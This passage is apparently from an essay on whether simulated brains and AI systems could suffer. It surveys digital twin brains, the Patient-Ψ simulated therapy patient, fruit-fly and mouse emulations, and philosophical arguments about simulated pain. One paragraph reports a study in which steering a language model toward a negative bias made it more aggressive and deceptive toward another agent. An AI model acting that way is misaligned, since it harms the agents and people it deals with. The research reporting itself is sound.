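Some twins simulate neurons instead of regional averages. *Digital Twin Brain simulation and manipulation of a functional brain network*, a preprint from March 2026, describes a "neuronal-scale" twin for studying mental illness. The twin shares its name with a very large platform. *The human digital twin brain in the resting state and in action* (Lu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) introduced that platform as a simulation of up to 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain contains. A later version, described in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2024), used up to 14,012 graphics processors to simulate up to 47.8 trillion synapses. These figures are the platform's maximum, and a twin of one patient may be much smaller. Even at the maximum, each neuron would have only about 560 synapses on average, while many real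 neurons have thousands.

The preprint's main experiment changed conductance, which is how easily electric current flows through a synapse. *On the Nonasymptotic Scaling Guarantee of Hyperparameter Estimation* (2026) describes how conductance works in a model that is also called the Digital Twin Brain. The model consists of point neurons with four types of synapse, two that excite a neuron and two that inhibit it. In simplified form, the current through a synapse is:

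current = conductance × (the synapse's target voltage − the neuron's voltage)

In that model, a neuron fires when its voltage rises to −50 millivolts. Suppose the voltage is −60. An excitatory synapse pushes it up toward 0, with a force proportional to the 60-millivolt gap. One type of inhibitory synapse pulls it down toward −70, with a force proportional to the 10-millivolt gap. Doubling the excitatory conductance doubles the upward push, so the neuron fires more often, while doubling the inhibitory conductance makes it fire less often.

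The March preprint built a twin for each participant from the anatomy of that person's brain and its activity during tasks. The twins reproduced a network, spanning the cortex and deeper regions, that is related to symptoms across several diagnoses. When the researchers raised and lowered the excitatory and inhibitory conductances, the network's response could go in either direction and varied from person to person. They used each twin's pattern of responses to sort people into groups and predict how their symptoms would develop over time. Scans of real people who had taken a drug supported one of the twins' predictions, that the network's response depends on its state beforehand.

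If these results hold up in peer review, the twin would be more useful than one that only reproduces a scan, because researchers could use it to try out a treatment. But the symptoms it predicts are the patient's. Its response to a change in conductance can predict low mood without the twin being in a low mood, just as a treadmill test can predict a heart attack without causing one. It is harder to say whether a twin could predict the effects of every psychiatric drug without modelling misery itself.

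A neuron-scale twin is closer to an emulation than a mean-field model is, because it simulates individual spikes. But it lacks accurate wiring. MRI shows bundles of fibres but not which neuron connects to which, so modellers have to fill in the individual connections by rule or at random. A person's memory of a humiliating day at school presumably depends on particular connections, so a twin could have 86 billion neurons and no trace of that memory.

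Another kind of twin produces behaviour as well as brain activity. *Digital Twin Brain Generating Multitask Behavior from Individual Connectome* describes a pair of artificial neural networks. The first uses a map of how activity in a person's brain regions varies together at rest to set up the second, which performs the same emotional and cognitive tasks as the person. This map is much coarser than the neuron-by-neuron connectomes of flies and worms. In a group of 228 people, the model predicted more than 90% of choices. Its predicted brain activity had a correlation of 0.84 with the real scans.

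The researchers could then alter the map and see what changed. *Digital Twin Brain*, another account of the model, reports that weakening connections among the limbic system (a group of regions involved in emotion) and several other areas changed the simulated emotional responses. The model is the most complete twin here in one respect, because it links a person's brain to that person's behaviour. But its makers trained it to match results, so it is a simulation rather than an emulation.

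### Patients who exist in a prompt

Trainee therapists usually practise on one another, and many find this unrealistic. In *Patient-Ψ*, Wang, Milani and colleagues (2024) built a simulated patient for trainees learning cognitive behavioural therapy, in which the therapist looks for the beliefs behind a patient's distress. The simulated patient uses GPT-4, a large language model, which is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next.

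Two clinical psychologists used summaries of real therapy transcripts to write 106 short descriptions of patients. Each description has eight parts, including the patient's history, core beliefs, ways of coping, thoughts in a particular situation, and resulting emotions and behaviour. For example, a description could be of a man whose father mocked his mistakes. He believes he is incompetent, so when his manager doesn't answer an email, he thinks he is about to lose his job, feels anxious and calls in sick. Of the 106 patients, 94 have a core belief that they are helpless and 60 feel anxious.

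The program prompts GPT-4 with one of these descriptions and has it play the patient in one of six styles, such as reserved, upset or eager to please. The trainee talks to the simulated patient, tries to work out the hidden beliefs, and compares their conclusions with the original description.

Twenty mental health experts and 13 social work students tried Patient-Ψ. The experts judged it to be closer to real patients than a plain version of GPT-4 prompted only to play someone with depression or anxiety. The students felt that it improved their skills and confidence more than their existing training did. However, each participant had only two sessions with each system, and the results are participants' own impressions, so they do not establish that the students became better therapists. Wang and colleagues also found that language models were poor at assessing how realistic the simulated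 patients were.

Patient-Ψ describes the patient's illness to GPT-4 in a few paragraphs of text. If the developers replaced the description of an anxious man with one of a cheerful man, the same GPT-4 would play the cheerful man, with no change to its internal settings. Since the anxious man is a character, his distress is no better evidence of suffering than the distress of a character in a novel.

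The novelist, though, may feel something while writing. The state described can differ from the state of the system that produces the description, so evidence about one is not automatically evidence about the other. The question also becomes harder when developers change the system itself. *Beyond Prompt* (2026) simulates patients with cognitive impairment by describing the patient to the model and also steering it, which means altering the numbers the model computes while it writes.

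### Disorder-like states in language models

Other researchers have looked for something like a disorder in the model itself. In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (2025), Ben-Zion and colleagues gave a language model anxiety scores based on its answers to a questionnaire. In *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* (2025), Lee, Hwang and colleagues criticise this and similar studies because a model can write anxious answers without any internal process resembling anxiety.

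Lee and colleagues instead studied what happens inside the model. They started from the network theory of mental disorders, in which symptoms keep one another going. For example, guilt can cause low mood, which can cause hopelessness, which can deepen the guilt. A person may then stay depressed long after the event that started it. They chose this theory partly because they could apply it to a computer without assuming that the computer has experiences.

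The study covered 12 openly available models and 12 symptoms, six of depression and six of mania. For each symptom, the researchers trained a tool to find a feature, which is a pattern in the model's internal numbers that becomes stronger when a sentence expresses that symptom. They could then add that pattern to the model's numbers while it was writing. Steering a model towards guilt in this way, for instance, makes it write guiltier answers.

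Their main experiment asked a model the same 30 questions about its symptoms in 50 successive rounds. For each question, the model saw its answers from the previous round to the other 29 questions, but not to that one. The researchers steered the model towards one symptom for the first 25 rounds and then stopped. Steering towards one symptom of depression also strengthened the others and had weaker effects on the symptoms of mania. Many of these changes lasted after the steering ended. The effects were stronger in larger models.

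This persistence has a simpler explanation. When the steering stops, the model's input still includes 29 gloomy answers from the previous round. A happy novelist who had to fill in the missing thirtieth answer would make it gloomy too. The "depression" continues because earlier gloomy answers lead to new ones, so deleting the text would end it, whereas a person's depression doesn't end when a written record of it is removed.

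Lee and colleagues reply to this kind of objection with another experiment. They gave models prompts that activated either one symptom or several together, then told the models to answer normally. If the models were only keeping their text consistent, Lee and colleagues argue, a single symptom should be harder to remove, because a text about one symptom is more coherent than a text about several. A single symptom was harder to remove in most models with fewer than 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but several together were harder to remove in larger models. The result in larger models is evidence against a simple preference for coherent text, but a character with guilt, low mood and hopelessness may also be more convincing than one with guilt alone, and so harder to drop. Lee and colleagues accept that they have not ruled out every alternative explanation.

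The system's behaviour is better evidence that it changed. The researchers had a steered model decide how to treat another model that asked for help, and play a game in which it could invest, do nothing or raid the other player's resources. Steering towards a negative bias made it less helpful and more aggressive, deceptive, apologetic and avoidant. The model was choosing actions in these tests, not just describing a mood, so the steering had done more than produce a sad character.

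But an active feature does not show whose symptom it represents. These features also become active when a model reads text that expresses the symptom, so a model summarising a grieving widow's letter would probably have an active feature for depressed mood. Lee and colleagues explicitly deny that their results are evidence that language models suffer or have mental disorders in the clinical sense.

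A useful test of a simulated patient such as Patient-Ψ would be to interrupt the therapy session and give the model an unrelated task, such as the resource game, without telling it to stay in character. If it played normally, the despair would belong only to the character. If it became hostile or gave up, playing the patient would have changed how the system works, but that wouldn't establish that it felt anything.

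The answer may also change as simulated patients acquire memories. *PatientHub* (2026), which proposes a common framework for such patients, cites AnnaAgent, a simulated therapy client that remembers earlier sessions. If gloomy text sustains a model's "depression", a patient that carries its history between sessions could stay in that state much longer.

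## How close are simulated animals to the animals they copy?

Simulated animals are the best candidates for an emulation because they are modeled on the nervous system itself, while most simulated patients are modeled on what people say, choose or show on a scan. The closest copy so far is of a fruit fly's brain. It reproduces many of the fly's reactions to sugar and dust, but it has no hunger or memory, and none of its neurons fire until someone stimulates it.

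### Worm, fish, fly and mouse

Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum conditions for an emulation cover only the brain's neurons, their connections and the timing of their spikes, so a model could qualify without a body, learning or neuromodulation. The model must have at least 90% of the brain's neurons according to the full report, or 95% according to the web edition.

By late 2025, researchers had got this far with four animals:

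| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Share of neurons recorded at once | Most complete models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | Complete | About half | 136 neurons in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Scanned, with checking still under way | About 80% | Separate circuits and abilities |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete | Roughly the top third of the brain | Nearly the whole brain, in point neurons |
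| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex | About 1% | The cortex, without the rest of the brain |

The worm ought to be the easiest animal to simulate. Researchers published its connectome in 1986, and an open project called OpenWorm has been building a digital worm since 2011. Yet BAAIWorm, a 2024 model that Zanichelli and colleagues consider a significant advance, includes fewer than half of the worm's neurons. It simulates each of those neurons in fine detail and connects them to a body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm can follow a chemical trail in a realistic zigzag, but it can't do most other things a living worm does, such as learn to avoid a smell that came with harm.

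Worm neurons are hard to simulate partly because they also send signals outside the wiring mapped in the connectome. Researchers activated neurons one at a time and measured the response in others, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The signals often took routes that the connectome would not predict, partly because neurons release neuropeptides, small molecules that can reach cells to which the neuron has no direct connection. The worm's genome encodes over 300 neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation of the worm that includes them.

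The larval zebrafish is transparent, so researchers can film activity across most of its brain, but they have mainly modelled one ability at a time. For example, a simulated larva called simZFish uses the apparent motion of its surroundings to hold its position in flowing water, as a real larva does. Its makers also built a robot that could do the same. Each unit in the model's network represents the average activity of many similar neurons, so simZFish reproduces one of the fish's skills but not its individual neurons.

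### Why data matter more than computing power

A single graphics processor can run a simple model of an insect's whole nervous system. A mouse brain made of simple neurons would need one or two terabytes of memory, which is more than one processor has but well within a supercomputer's capacity. Memory and the links between processors still limit simulations at that scale, but Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a lack of data is the more fundamental limit.

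A connectome can look the same whether or not a spike in one neuron makes another fire. Suppose neuron A makes ten synapses onto neuron B, and B fires when its voltage rises by 7 millivolts. A spike in A will make B fire if each synapse adds 1 millivolt, but not if each adds half a millivolt.

Modellers can try to work out the missing connection strengths by recording brain activity, but the recordings are also incomplete. Nobody has recorded single spikes from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The usual method, calcium imaging, makes active neurons glow and often takes only 1 to 30 pictures a second, which is too slow to catch every spike. The recordings and the connectome also tend to come from different animals.

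Several models might fit even a perfect recording of a brain's activity, just as two different settings of a digital twin of a brain can match the same scan. To tell the models apart, researchers have to intervene, for instance by switching a neuron on with light and seeing what changes.

Predicting an animal's neural activity can take a lot of data. One group trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the worms' neurons would do next. The predictions held for about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reaching 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

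Mouse brain tissue scatters light so strongly that microscopes can follow single cells only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect that modellers will use the wiring and molecules of most mouse neurons to predict their behaviour, applying rules learned in smaller animals. Nobody knows those rules yet, and faster computers would not solve that problem.

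### A fly's brain in point neurons

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the fly's connectome into a working model of almost the whole brain. The model is usually described as having about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, but Zanichelli and colleagues count just over 127,400 neurons. That is about 91% of the brain, which meets the 90% threshold for a whole brain but not the 95% one.

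Each neuron works like a leaky bucket. Incoming spikes raise its voltage, which leaks away again between them. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. A simplified version of the equation is:

rate of change of V = (resting voltage − V) / τ + input from other neurons

V is the neuron's voltage, and τ sets how slowly it leaks. The strength of the input from one neuron to another is:

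strength = W × number of synapses × sign

The sign is +1 if the first neuron excites the second and −1 if it inhibits it. W is the same for every connection in the brain, so a connection with 20 synapses is four times as strong as one with five. W was also the only number that Shiu and colleagues had to fit. They fitted it to a well-known reaction, setting W so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, the motor neuron that extends its proboscis (the feeding tube) fires at about 80% of its maximum.

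With that one adjustment, the model got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right. Shiu and colleagues checked these predictions against recordings from real flies and experiments in which they silenced or activated the same neurons in the animal. The model also helped show that one group of taste neurons suppresses feeding.

This is good evidence that much of a fly's response to sugar follows from its wiring. But the tests mostly covered feeding and antennal grooming, two reactions with well-understood circuits. They provide much less evidence about courtship, sleep or fear, if flies feel fear.

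The model's simplifications also matter more for some purposes than for others. It has no neuromodulation, so the neurons that release dopamine, serotonin and octopamine act like any other excitatory neuron. No neuron fires spontaneously, whereas a living fly's brain is active even when the fly is at rest. The connections never change, so activating the model's bitter-taste neurons for the thousandth time would affect it in much the same way as the first.

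The model comes close to the minimum for an emulation. It is weakest in representing the diversity of cell types. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that every neuron in the model has the same threshold, resting voltage and synaptic delay. The neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons.

### Eon's virtual fly

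In March 2026 Eon Systems, a start-up that hopes to emulate human brains, released a video of this brain model connected to a simulated body. The fly walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust off itself, walks on and eats. Shiu is a member of the Eon team and co-wrote the brain emulation report, in which he declares that he owns shares in Eon.

According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the program repeats a cycle of four steps. When the fly stops to groom, for example:

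1. Virtual dust activates the neurons that sense touch on the antennae.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, and activity spreads through the connectome.
3. The program reads a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. Activity in one type of descending neuron means "groom the antennae".
4. A separate program, the body controller, moves the front legs for 15 milliseconds. This changes what the fly senses, and the cycle begins again.

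Eon's team chose by hand which output neurons control the simulated fly's body and how strongly some of their signals affect it. Two types of neuron steer the fly, another sets its walking speed, and a motor neuron for the proboscis starts feeding. A living fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, which work in groups.

The simulated body, called NeuroMechFly, has 87 joints. Its six legs are controlled by walking controllers that learned their movements by imitating real flies, rather than by the brain model. Eon compares this to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. A separate model supplies the visual system's activity, but Eon calls it somewhat "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does.

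A few days after the video appeared, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." His colleagues claimed much less in their technical account, where they called the fly a work in progress and acknowledged that internal states, learning and hormonal changes were largely missing. They also warned against taking it as proof that wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

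Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who want brain emulation to succeed. According to the Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, a simulated body that can already walk and groom can hide the failures of the brain that steers it. Even random signals could make the body move in ways that look like a fly's behaviour. A simple script could produce much the same video by making the body groom when there is dust, eat when there is sugar, and otherwise keep walking.

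Andregg has replied that uploading comes in degrees. But if a brain model with a fly's wiring is enough for a partial upload, Shiu's model was one before Eon gave it a body. The Carboncopies Foundation proposes a stricter test. The model's neurons must fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, including when the fly isn't performing a task, so a model without spontaneous activity can't pass.

The critics are right about the video, but Shiu and colleagues tested the 164 earlier predictions without a simulated body, so the criticism doesn't undermine them. Those tests are better evidence than the video that the model resembles real flies. The same caution would apply to signs of distress. Eon has found that a looming object activates escape neurons in its brain model, but it hasn't yet given the body an escape response. If a later version leaps away from a simulated swatter, it might look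 frightened only because a controller has learned to leap like a fly.

### The flies of September 2026

Eon's fly also lacked a ventral nerve cord, which is the insect counterpart of the spinal cord and helps turn the brain's commands into movement. A newer connectome, of a male fruit fly, includes the brain and the nerve cord, with about 166,000 neurons between them. Google Research and its partners publicised it on 3 September 2026, and within weeks hundreds of demonstrations were online. In these, virtual flies appeared to play the rhythm game Beat Saber, run around in Super Mario 64, trade cryptocurrency and live on people's computer desktops.

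Some people found the virtual fly disturbing. Mineault mentions a Reddit user who suggested it was being tortured, and replies that nobody has uploaded a fly, that "virtual fly brains are not conscious", and that no fly is in torment.

Mineault found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could locate did not run a full loop from sensation through the connectome to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber fly said that it had trained too heavily on one song, couldn't play others and made little use of visual input. In other projects, a flexible learning program sits on top of the connectome and produces most of the behavior. A "fly" that keeps dying in a video game may therefore be an ordinary game-playing program that contains a fly's wiring diagram.

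This is a good reason not to read suffering into the videos. It would be weaker if someone built a simulated fly whose senses, brain and nerve cord did work together, but Mineault describes that as an open research problem.

In *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, the blogger Matt Webb (2026) also thinks the connectome is unlikely to be sentient, but the demonstrations make him queasy. The wiring comes from a living animal, and he sees a small chance that it will be an ancestor of software that can feel. The lack of respect bothers him, and he asks what people will do with a connectome from a cat or a human baby if they treat a fly's as a toy.

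Webb doesn't want the experiments to stop, and he points out that scientists have bred and killed countless living flies for both serious and frivolous purposes. His worry is more like the concern about the person who pinches a simulated mouse's tail than the concern about the mouse.

### A mouse cortex on a supercomputer

The simulated mouse cortex announced in November 2025 has much more detailed neurons than the fly model, but much less accurate wiring. The Allen Institute in Seattle built it with Japan's University of Electro-Communications and other partners, and it runs on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It has nearly ten million neurons in 86 connected regions, though the paper's title rounds this down to 9 million (UEC, 2025).

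Each simulated neuron has a branching shape like that of a real cell. The program divides the neuron into compartments and calculates how ions flow and how the voltage changes in each one. Simulating one second of activity takes up to 32 seconds.

The Fugaku model's main advance is the detail inside each neuron, not the number of neurons. *Digital Twin Brain* lists an older mouse-scale model with 8 million neurons and 6,300 synapses for each. That is about 50 billion synapses, nearly twice the 26 billion in the Fugaku model. A later network had 1.86 billion neurons, and Japan's K computer took 41 minutes to simulate one second of it.

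The modellers couldn't have copied the simulation's wiring from a mouse, because the largest piece of mouse brain that researchers have densely mapped at the level of synapses is a cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole. They used the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and connections between brain areas instead. The simulation therefore has the general layout of a mouse cortex but not the connections of any particular mouse. It doesn't meet the minimum for an emulation of a mouse brain, because it has only about a seventh of the brain's neurons and no complete connectome.

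The simulation also has no subcortical regions, such as the thalamus, which passes most signals from the senses to the cortex, and the hypothalamus, which helps control hunger and stress hormones. The Allen Institute shows the cortex in a resting state and describes no body, sensory input or plasticity. The simulation can't reproduce a pinch to the tail, because it has no tail and no pathway that would carry the signal to the cortex.

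Researchers have added some of these things to smaller models. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an Allen Institute model of about 230,000 neurons in the mouse's visual cortex that receives films through a simulated thalamus. The Blue Brain Project modelled 4.2 million neurons of a rat's cortex and imitated the movement of a whisker by injecting current into the neurons that carry its signals. The same model had one group of settings for an "awake" rat, meaning that the pattern of activity resembled that of an awake animal, and another for an anaesthetised rat.

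Human-scale simulations have grown as well. *CerebroSim* (September 2026) describes a whole-brain simulator on the LineShine supercomputer with 100 trillion synapses, about twice the maximum of the human-scale platform used for psychiatric twins. Spread over 86 billion neurons, that would be about 1,160 synapses each. But the largest piece of human brain mapped in this way is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, so nobody knows which neurons most of the simulated synapses should connect.

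### What the models leave out

An injured animal may guard the wound, eat less, sleep badly and avoid the place where it was hurt. Current simulated animals lack most of what produces these changes.

Simulated animals mostly have no injury signals. Eon Systems describes inputs to its simulated fly for taste, smell, vision and touch on the antennae, but none for heat or damage to the body. A bitter taste is unpleasant to a living fly, but in the model it is activity in a group of neurons that changes whether the simulated fly feeds.

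Simulated animals also have few internal states. Eon's team points out that a living fly's response to a stimulus depends on hunger, arousal, mating and recent experience. Isolation can disrupt a fly's sleep and make it more aggressive, and hungry flies often prefer cooler places than well-fed flies do. The virtual fly wouldn't behave differently after a day without company or food, so it can't be lonely or hungry even in that limited sense.

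Many of these states depend on neuromodulators and hormones. Studies have found between 500 and 850 peptides in the mouse brain, about half of them classical neuropeptides (reported by Zanichelli and colleagues). They include enkephalins and dynorphins, opioids made by the body that help regulate pain. Sensors exist for only a few of these molecules, so modellers often lack the data to include them. The whole-brain model of schizophrenia has adjustable dopamine but doesn't include individual neurons for it to act on.

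Eon's simulated fly also doesn't learn, so it could meet the same harm every day without coming to expect it. A living male fly remembers being rejected by a female, and even a zebrafish larva can learn to avoid a place where it received electric shocks. The simple agent that learns to avoid a hot stove does better than Eon's fly in this respect, although it has no brain and stores only two numbers.

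Some of these gaps may close soon. In May 2026 the Allen Institute reported that scientists expect full emulations of the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish within three to eight years, and of the human brain in a few decades. The minimum conditions for an emulation don't include neuromodulators, hormones or learning, so the first model to meet them might still lack these features. Researchers have a scientific reason to add them regardless of which ones matter morally, because a real fly's response to sugar depends on whether it has just eaten.

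## Can a simulated pain be felt?

Suppose that researchers fill every gap in today's animal models. They build an emulation of a mouse with all its neurons, accurate wiring, hormones, learning and a simulated body, and run it on a supercomputer. When someone pinches its simulated tail, it squeals, guards the tail and avoids that corner of its cage for days. There is a short argument that it is in pain:

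1. Being in pain consists in having a certain causal organisation.
2. A good enough emulation of an animal in pain has that organisation.
3. So the emulation is in pain.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

A causal organisation is a pattern of causes and effects, whatever it is made of. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers describes one by listing its components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which each component's next state depends on the others and on outside inputs. For example, a much simplified version of the spinal circuit that makes rubbing a bumped elbow help has three components: a pain fibre, a touch neuron and a projection neuron. Each is either active or silent, and the projection neuron becomes active if the pain fibre was active and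 the touch neuron was silent. Three electrical relays could follow the same rule, and so could three people with flags. Nobody thinks the relays would be in pain, but the argument concerns the far larger organisation of a whole brain.

The argument also works with a weaker first premise. Chalmers claims that, given the laws of nature, anything with the same organisation as a brain in pain will feel the same pain, but not that pain is nothing more than organisation.

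### Fire or arithmetic?

The best-known objection to the idea that a simulated pain could be felt comes from the philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. Searle thought it was a mistake to expect a computer simulation of pain to hurt, just as it would be to expect a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood or a simulated rainstorm to get anyone wet.

Searle's paper is mainly about whether a program could understand language. He considered a program that copies every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker, then imagined a man doing the same with water pipes. The man follows an instruction book that tells him which valves to open, and each connection between pipes corresponds to a synapse. The system produces correct answers in Chinese, but Searle found it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. In his view, such a system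 copies the pattern of the brain's activity but not the brain's power to produce a mind, which may depend on chemistry as much as photosynthesis does. He was sure that running a program could never be enough to produce a mind, but he left open whether materials other than neurons could have that power.

The usual reply is that simulating some things produces the real thing. A contributor to the online discussion *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* points out that a simulated calculator really adds, and an emulated Atari console really lets you play the game. If the simulated calculator adds 7 and 5, it gets 12, and you can use that answer when paying a real bill.

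Chalmers's *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (1993) gives a test for whether a simulation would have a property or only represent it. A property passes if it remains when everything about a system is changed except its pattern of causes and effects. Flying fails, because an aeroplane can sit on the ground with the same pattern inside it. Digestion also fails, because metal parts interacting in the same pattern as a stomach's won't break down food, but adding passes. A simulation with the same pattern as the original system will have any property that passes and will only represent the others.

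The dispute is then whether simulated pain is like simulated fire, which burns nothing, or like simulated arithmetic, which is still arithmetic. In *The causal topography of cognition*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2012) sides with Searle and compares the mind to a furnace, which a computer can simulate without heating a house. He thinks people are tempted to treat the mind differently only because no one can observe a mind other than their own.

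The fire comparison is weaker than it looks. A simulated fire burns nothing outside the computer, but a real mouse's pain doesn't hurt anyone outside the mouse either. If an emulated mouse were in pain, the emulated mouse would feel it, so the lack of any effect outside the computer is no evidence against its pain. The calculator comparison doesn't settle the matter either, because simulating a calculation produces a real one, but pain may not be a calculation. Much of what pain does is carry information about where an injury is and what to avoid, which a computer can handle, but it is disputed whether the feeling comes with the information.

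Searle also argued that the symbols in a computer mean nothing to the computer. This argument may not cover every kind of suffering, because it concerns mental states that are about something, such as the belief that it is raining. Searle notes that undirected anxiety and depression are not about anything. Even if he is right about meaning, it would take a separate argument to show that a model of undirected anxiety feels nothing.

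### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers tries to resolve the disagreement with a thought experiment. A man at a noisy basketball game has a throbbing headache. Surgeons replace one of his neurons with a silicon chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did. They replace the rest one by one until his whole brain is silicon. Because each chip responds as the neuron did, his behaviour never changes. At every stage he rubs his temples and, if a doctor asks, rates the pain at 8 out of 10.

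If silicon cannot support feeling, the headache must disappear as the surgeons replace the neurons. It might vanish all at once when they replace one particular neuron. Chalmers thinks this very unlikely, because it would require an abrupt break at an arbitrary point in the laws of nature, unlike any other.

The other possibility is that the headache fades gradually as silicon replaces the neurons. Halfway through, the patient, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would feel only a mild twinge but would still say, and believe, that his head was throbbing. He would be conscious and able to reason as well as ever, yet wrong about almost everything he was experiencing. Chalmers finds this implausible too, and concludes that the silicon brain would feel the full headache. He offers this as a reason to think that organisation is enough for experience, not as a proof.

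Searle imagined a different outcome, in which the patient notices with horror that he is going blind but hears his own voice calmly describing what is in front of him. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's head could be having the horrified thought. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before, and someone who thinks silicon has no mind can't plausibly attribute the horror to the chips.

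The main objection is that replacing a patient's neurons with chips may never produce someone like Joe, who definitely feels a twinge and mistakes it for throbbing. *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025) compares the patient to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers replace with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some point it is unclear whether the statue still counts as a bronze, but it never becomes a bronze of anyone else. Suppose that a headache is a pattern of activity in a brain, and that only living neural tissue counts as a brain. As the chips accumulate, it becomes unclear whether the patient still has a brain, and therefore whether he has the headache, but he never has a different, fainter headache.

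This reply depends on two controversial assumptions. One is that consciousness can have borderline cases, in which there is no definite answer about whether someone feels anything. Chalmers and many other philosophers doubt this. Mogensen responds that minds evolved gradually from single cells, so a sharp boundary would be surprising.

The other assumption is that a conscious experience belongs to the brain's activity as a whole. Suppose instead that each part of the brain produces its own share of experience. If surgeons then replaced only the neurons involved in pain, the patient would definitely go on seeing and hearing, but he would complain of a headache he no longer had, and be just as mistaken as Joe. To avoid this, Mogensen has to hold that after the surgery the patient would have either his whole experience or none of it, or that there would be no definite answer as to which.

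The philosopher Ned Block, whose objection Mogensen reports, accepts that Joe could exist. People with Anton syndrome are blind but insist that they can see, so people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Chalmers answers that their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not. But his only reason for calling Joe unimpaired is that Joe's organisation is normal, and Block replies that this assumes that only organisation matters.

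In a second version of the thought experiment, a switch alternates between part of the patient's brain and a silicon copy of it. Flipping the switch repeatedly would change his experience each time without his noticing, which Chalmers finds even harder to believe. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, does not find this absurd, because the front of the brain would receive the same signals either way. According to Mogensen, Chalmers now considers gradual replacement the stronger argument.

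These replies show that someone can consistently deny that organisation is enough for pain, but they give little positive reason to think a silicon brain would feel no pain. The thought experiment therefore supports the first premise but does not prove it.

### Does a supercomputer have the right organisation?

In Chalmers's thought experiment, surgeons replace each neuron with a separate chip, but a supercomputer uses each processor to calculate many neurons in turn. So even if the man whose neurons were replaced has a headache, it doesn't follow that an emulation of him would.

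One requirement, according to Chalmers, is that the simulation match the brain in enough detail to determine how the system would behave in any situation. He thinks a match at the level of neurons is probably enough. The current model of the fruit fly's brain falls far short, since its neurons all have the same threshold and its connections never change. The argument from organisation therefore gives no reason to think the model feels what a fly feels, if a fly feels anything.

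The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) points out in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that the brain might also depend on continuous electromagnetic fields, fine differences in timing, and chemicals that drift freely between cells. Digital computers can usually only approximate these processes. Like Sandberg and Bostrom, Chalmers thinks that errors smaller than the brain's own noise don't matter. This is a good answer to worries about precision, but it doesn't apply to a model that leaves out the chemicals or the timing altogether.

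It is also hard to decide when a physical object is running a program. *Why Computers Can't Feel Pain* (Bishop, 2009) builds on an argument about this by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. A rock on a windowsill changes slightly from moment to moment. If we label its condition at the first and third moments "A" and at the second and fourth "B", the rock has apparently run a program that passes through the states A, B, A, B. By the same reasoning, if running the right program were enough for pain, there would be pain in every rock.

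Chalmers answers that the rock hasn't run the program, because running a program also depends on what would have happened under different conditions. If nobody had pinched the emulated mouse, the computer would have simulated it continuing to eat. Labels attached to a rock afterwards don't make it true that the rock would have done the same. A computer meets the condition because changing the stored voltage of one neuron changes what happens to the others.

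But those changes always pass through the processor. Chalmers thinks that makes no difference. He imagines tiny demons doing the work of the neurons, then fewer demons each doing the work of several, until a single demon keeps track of the whole brain on slips of paper. He thinks the system as a whole would feel the headache, even though the demon wouldn't.

### The physical wiring

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, implies the opposite answer about the demon. Under the theory, consciousness depends on how strongly a system's physical parts affect one another as a whole, which is measured by a quantity called Φ (phi).

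Suppose two switches each copy the other's position once a second. If you know both positions now, you know both positions a second from now. If you cut the wires between them, you can no longer predict either one, so the pair does something that its halves don't do separately. If each switch instead keeps its own position, cutting the wires changes nothing, and Φ is zero.

An ordinary computer has many switches, but each responds to only a few others at a time, and they are connected in much the same way whether the machine is forecasting rain or emulating a mouse. Supporters of the theory conclude that even a perfect emulation of a human brain on such a machine would feel little or nothing. More detail in the program wouldn't change this, because the program doesn't affect how the machine is built.

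The answer could be different for specialised brain-like hardware. If engineers built a machine with a separate physical component for each neuron and a physical connection for each synapse, so that the components affected one another as neurons do, its Φ could be high and it might feel the same pain as the animal. An ordinary computer could produce identical results without being in pain. Some chips sold as "brain-like" would not meet this description, because they use one circuit to simulate many neurons in turn.

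Under this theory, the man with one chip per neuron could still have his headache. But if engineers then merged the chips step by step into a single processor, his consciousness would shrink while he complained as loudly as before. The theory's supporters therefore have to accept that someone rather like Joe could exist. Critics also object that a large enough grid of simple switches would have a high Φ even if it did nothing that resembled thinking.

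### Living bodies

Seth questions whether any computation is enough for consciousness, whatever machine carries it out. He argues that only living things are conscious, though not necessarily all of them.

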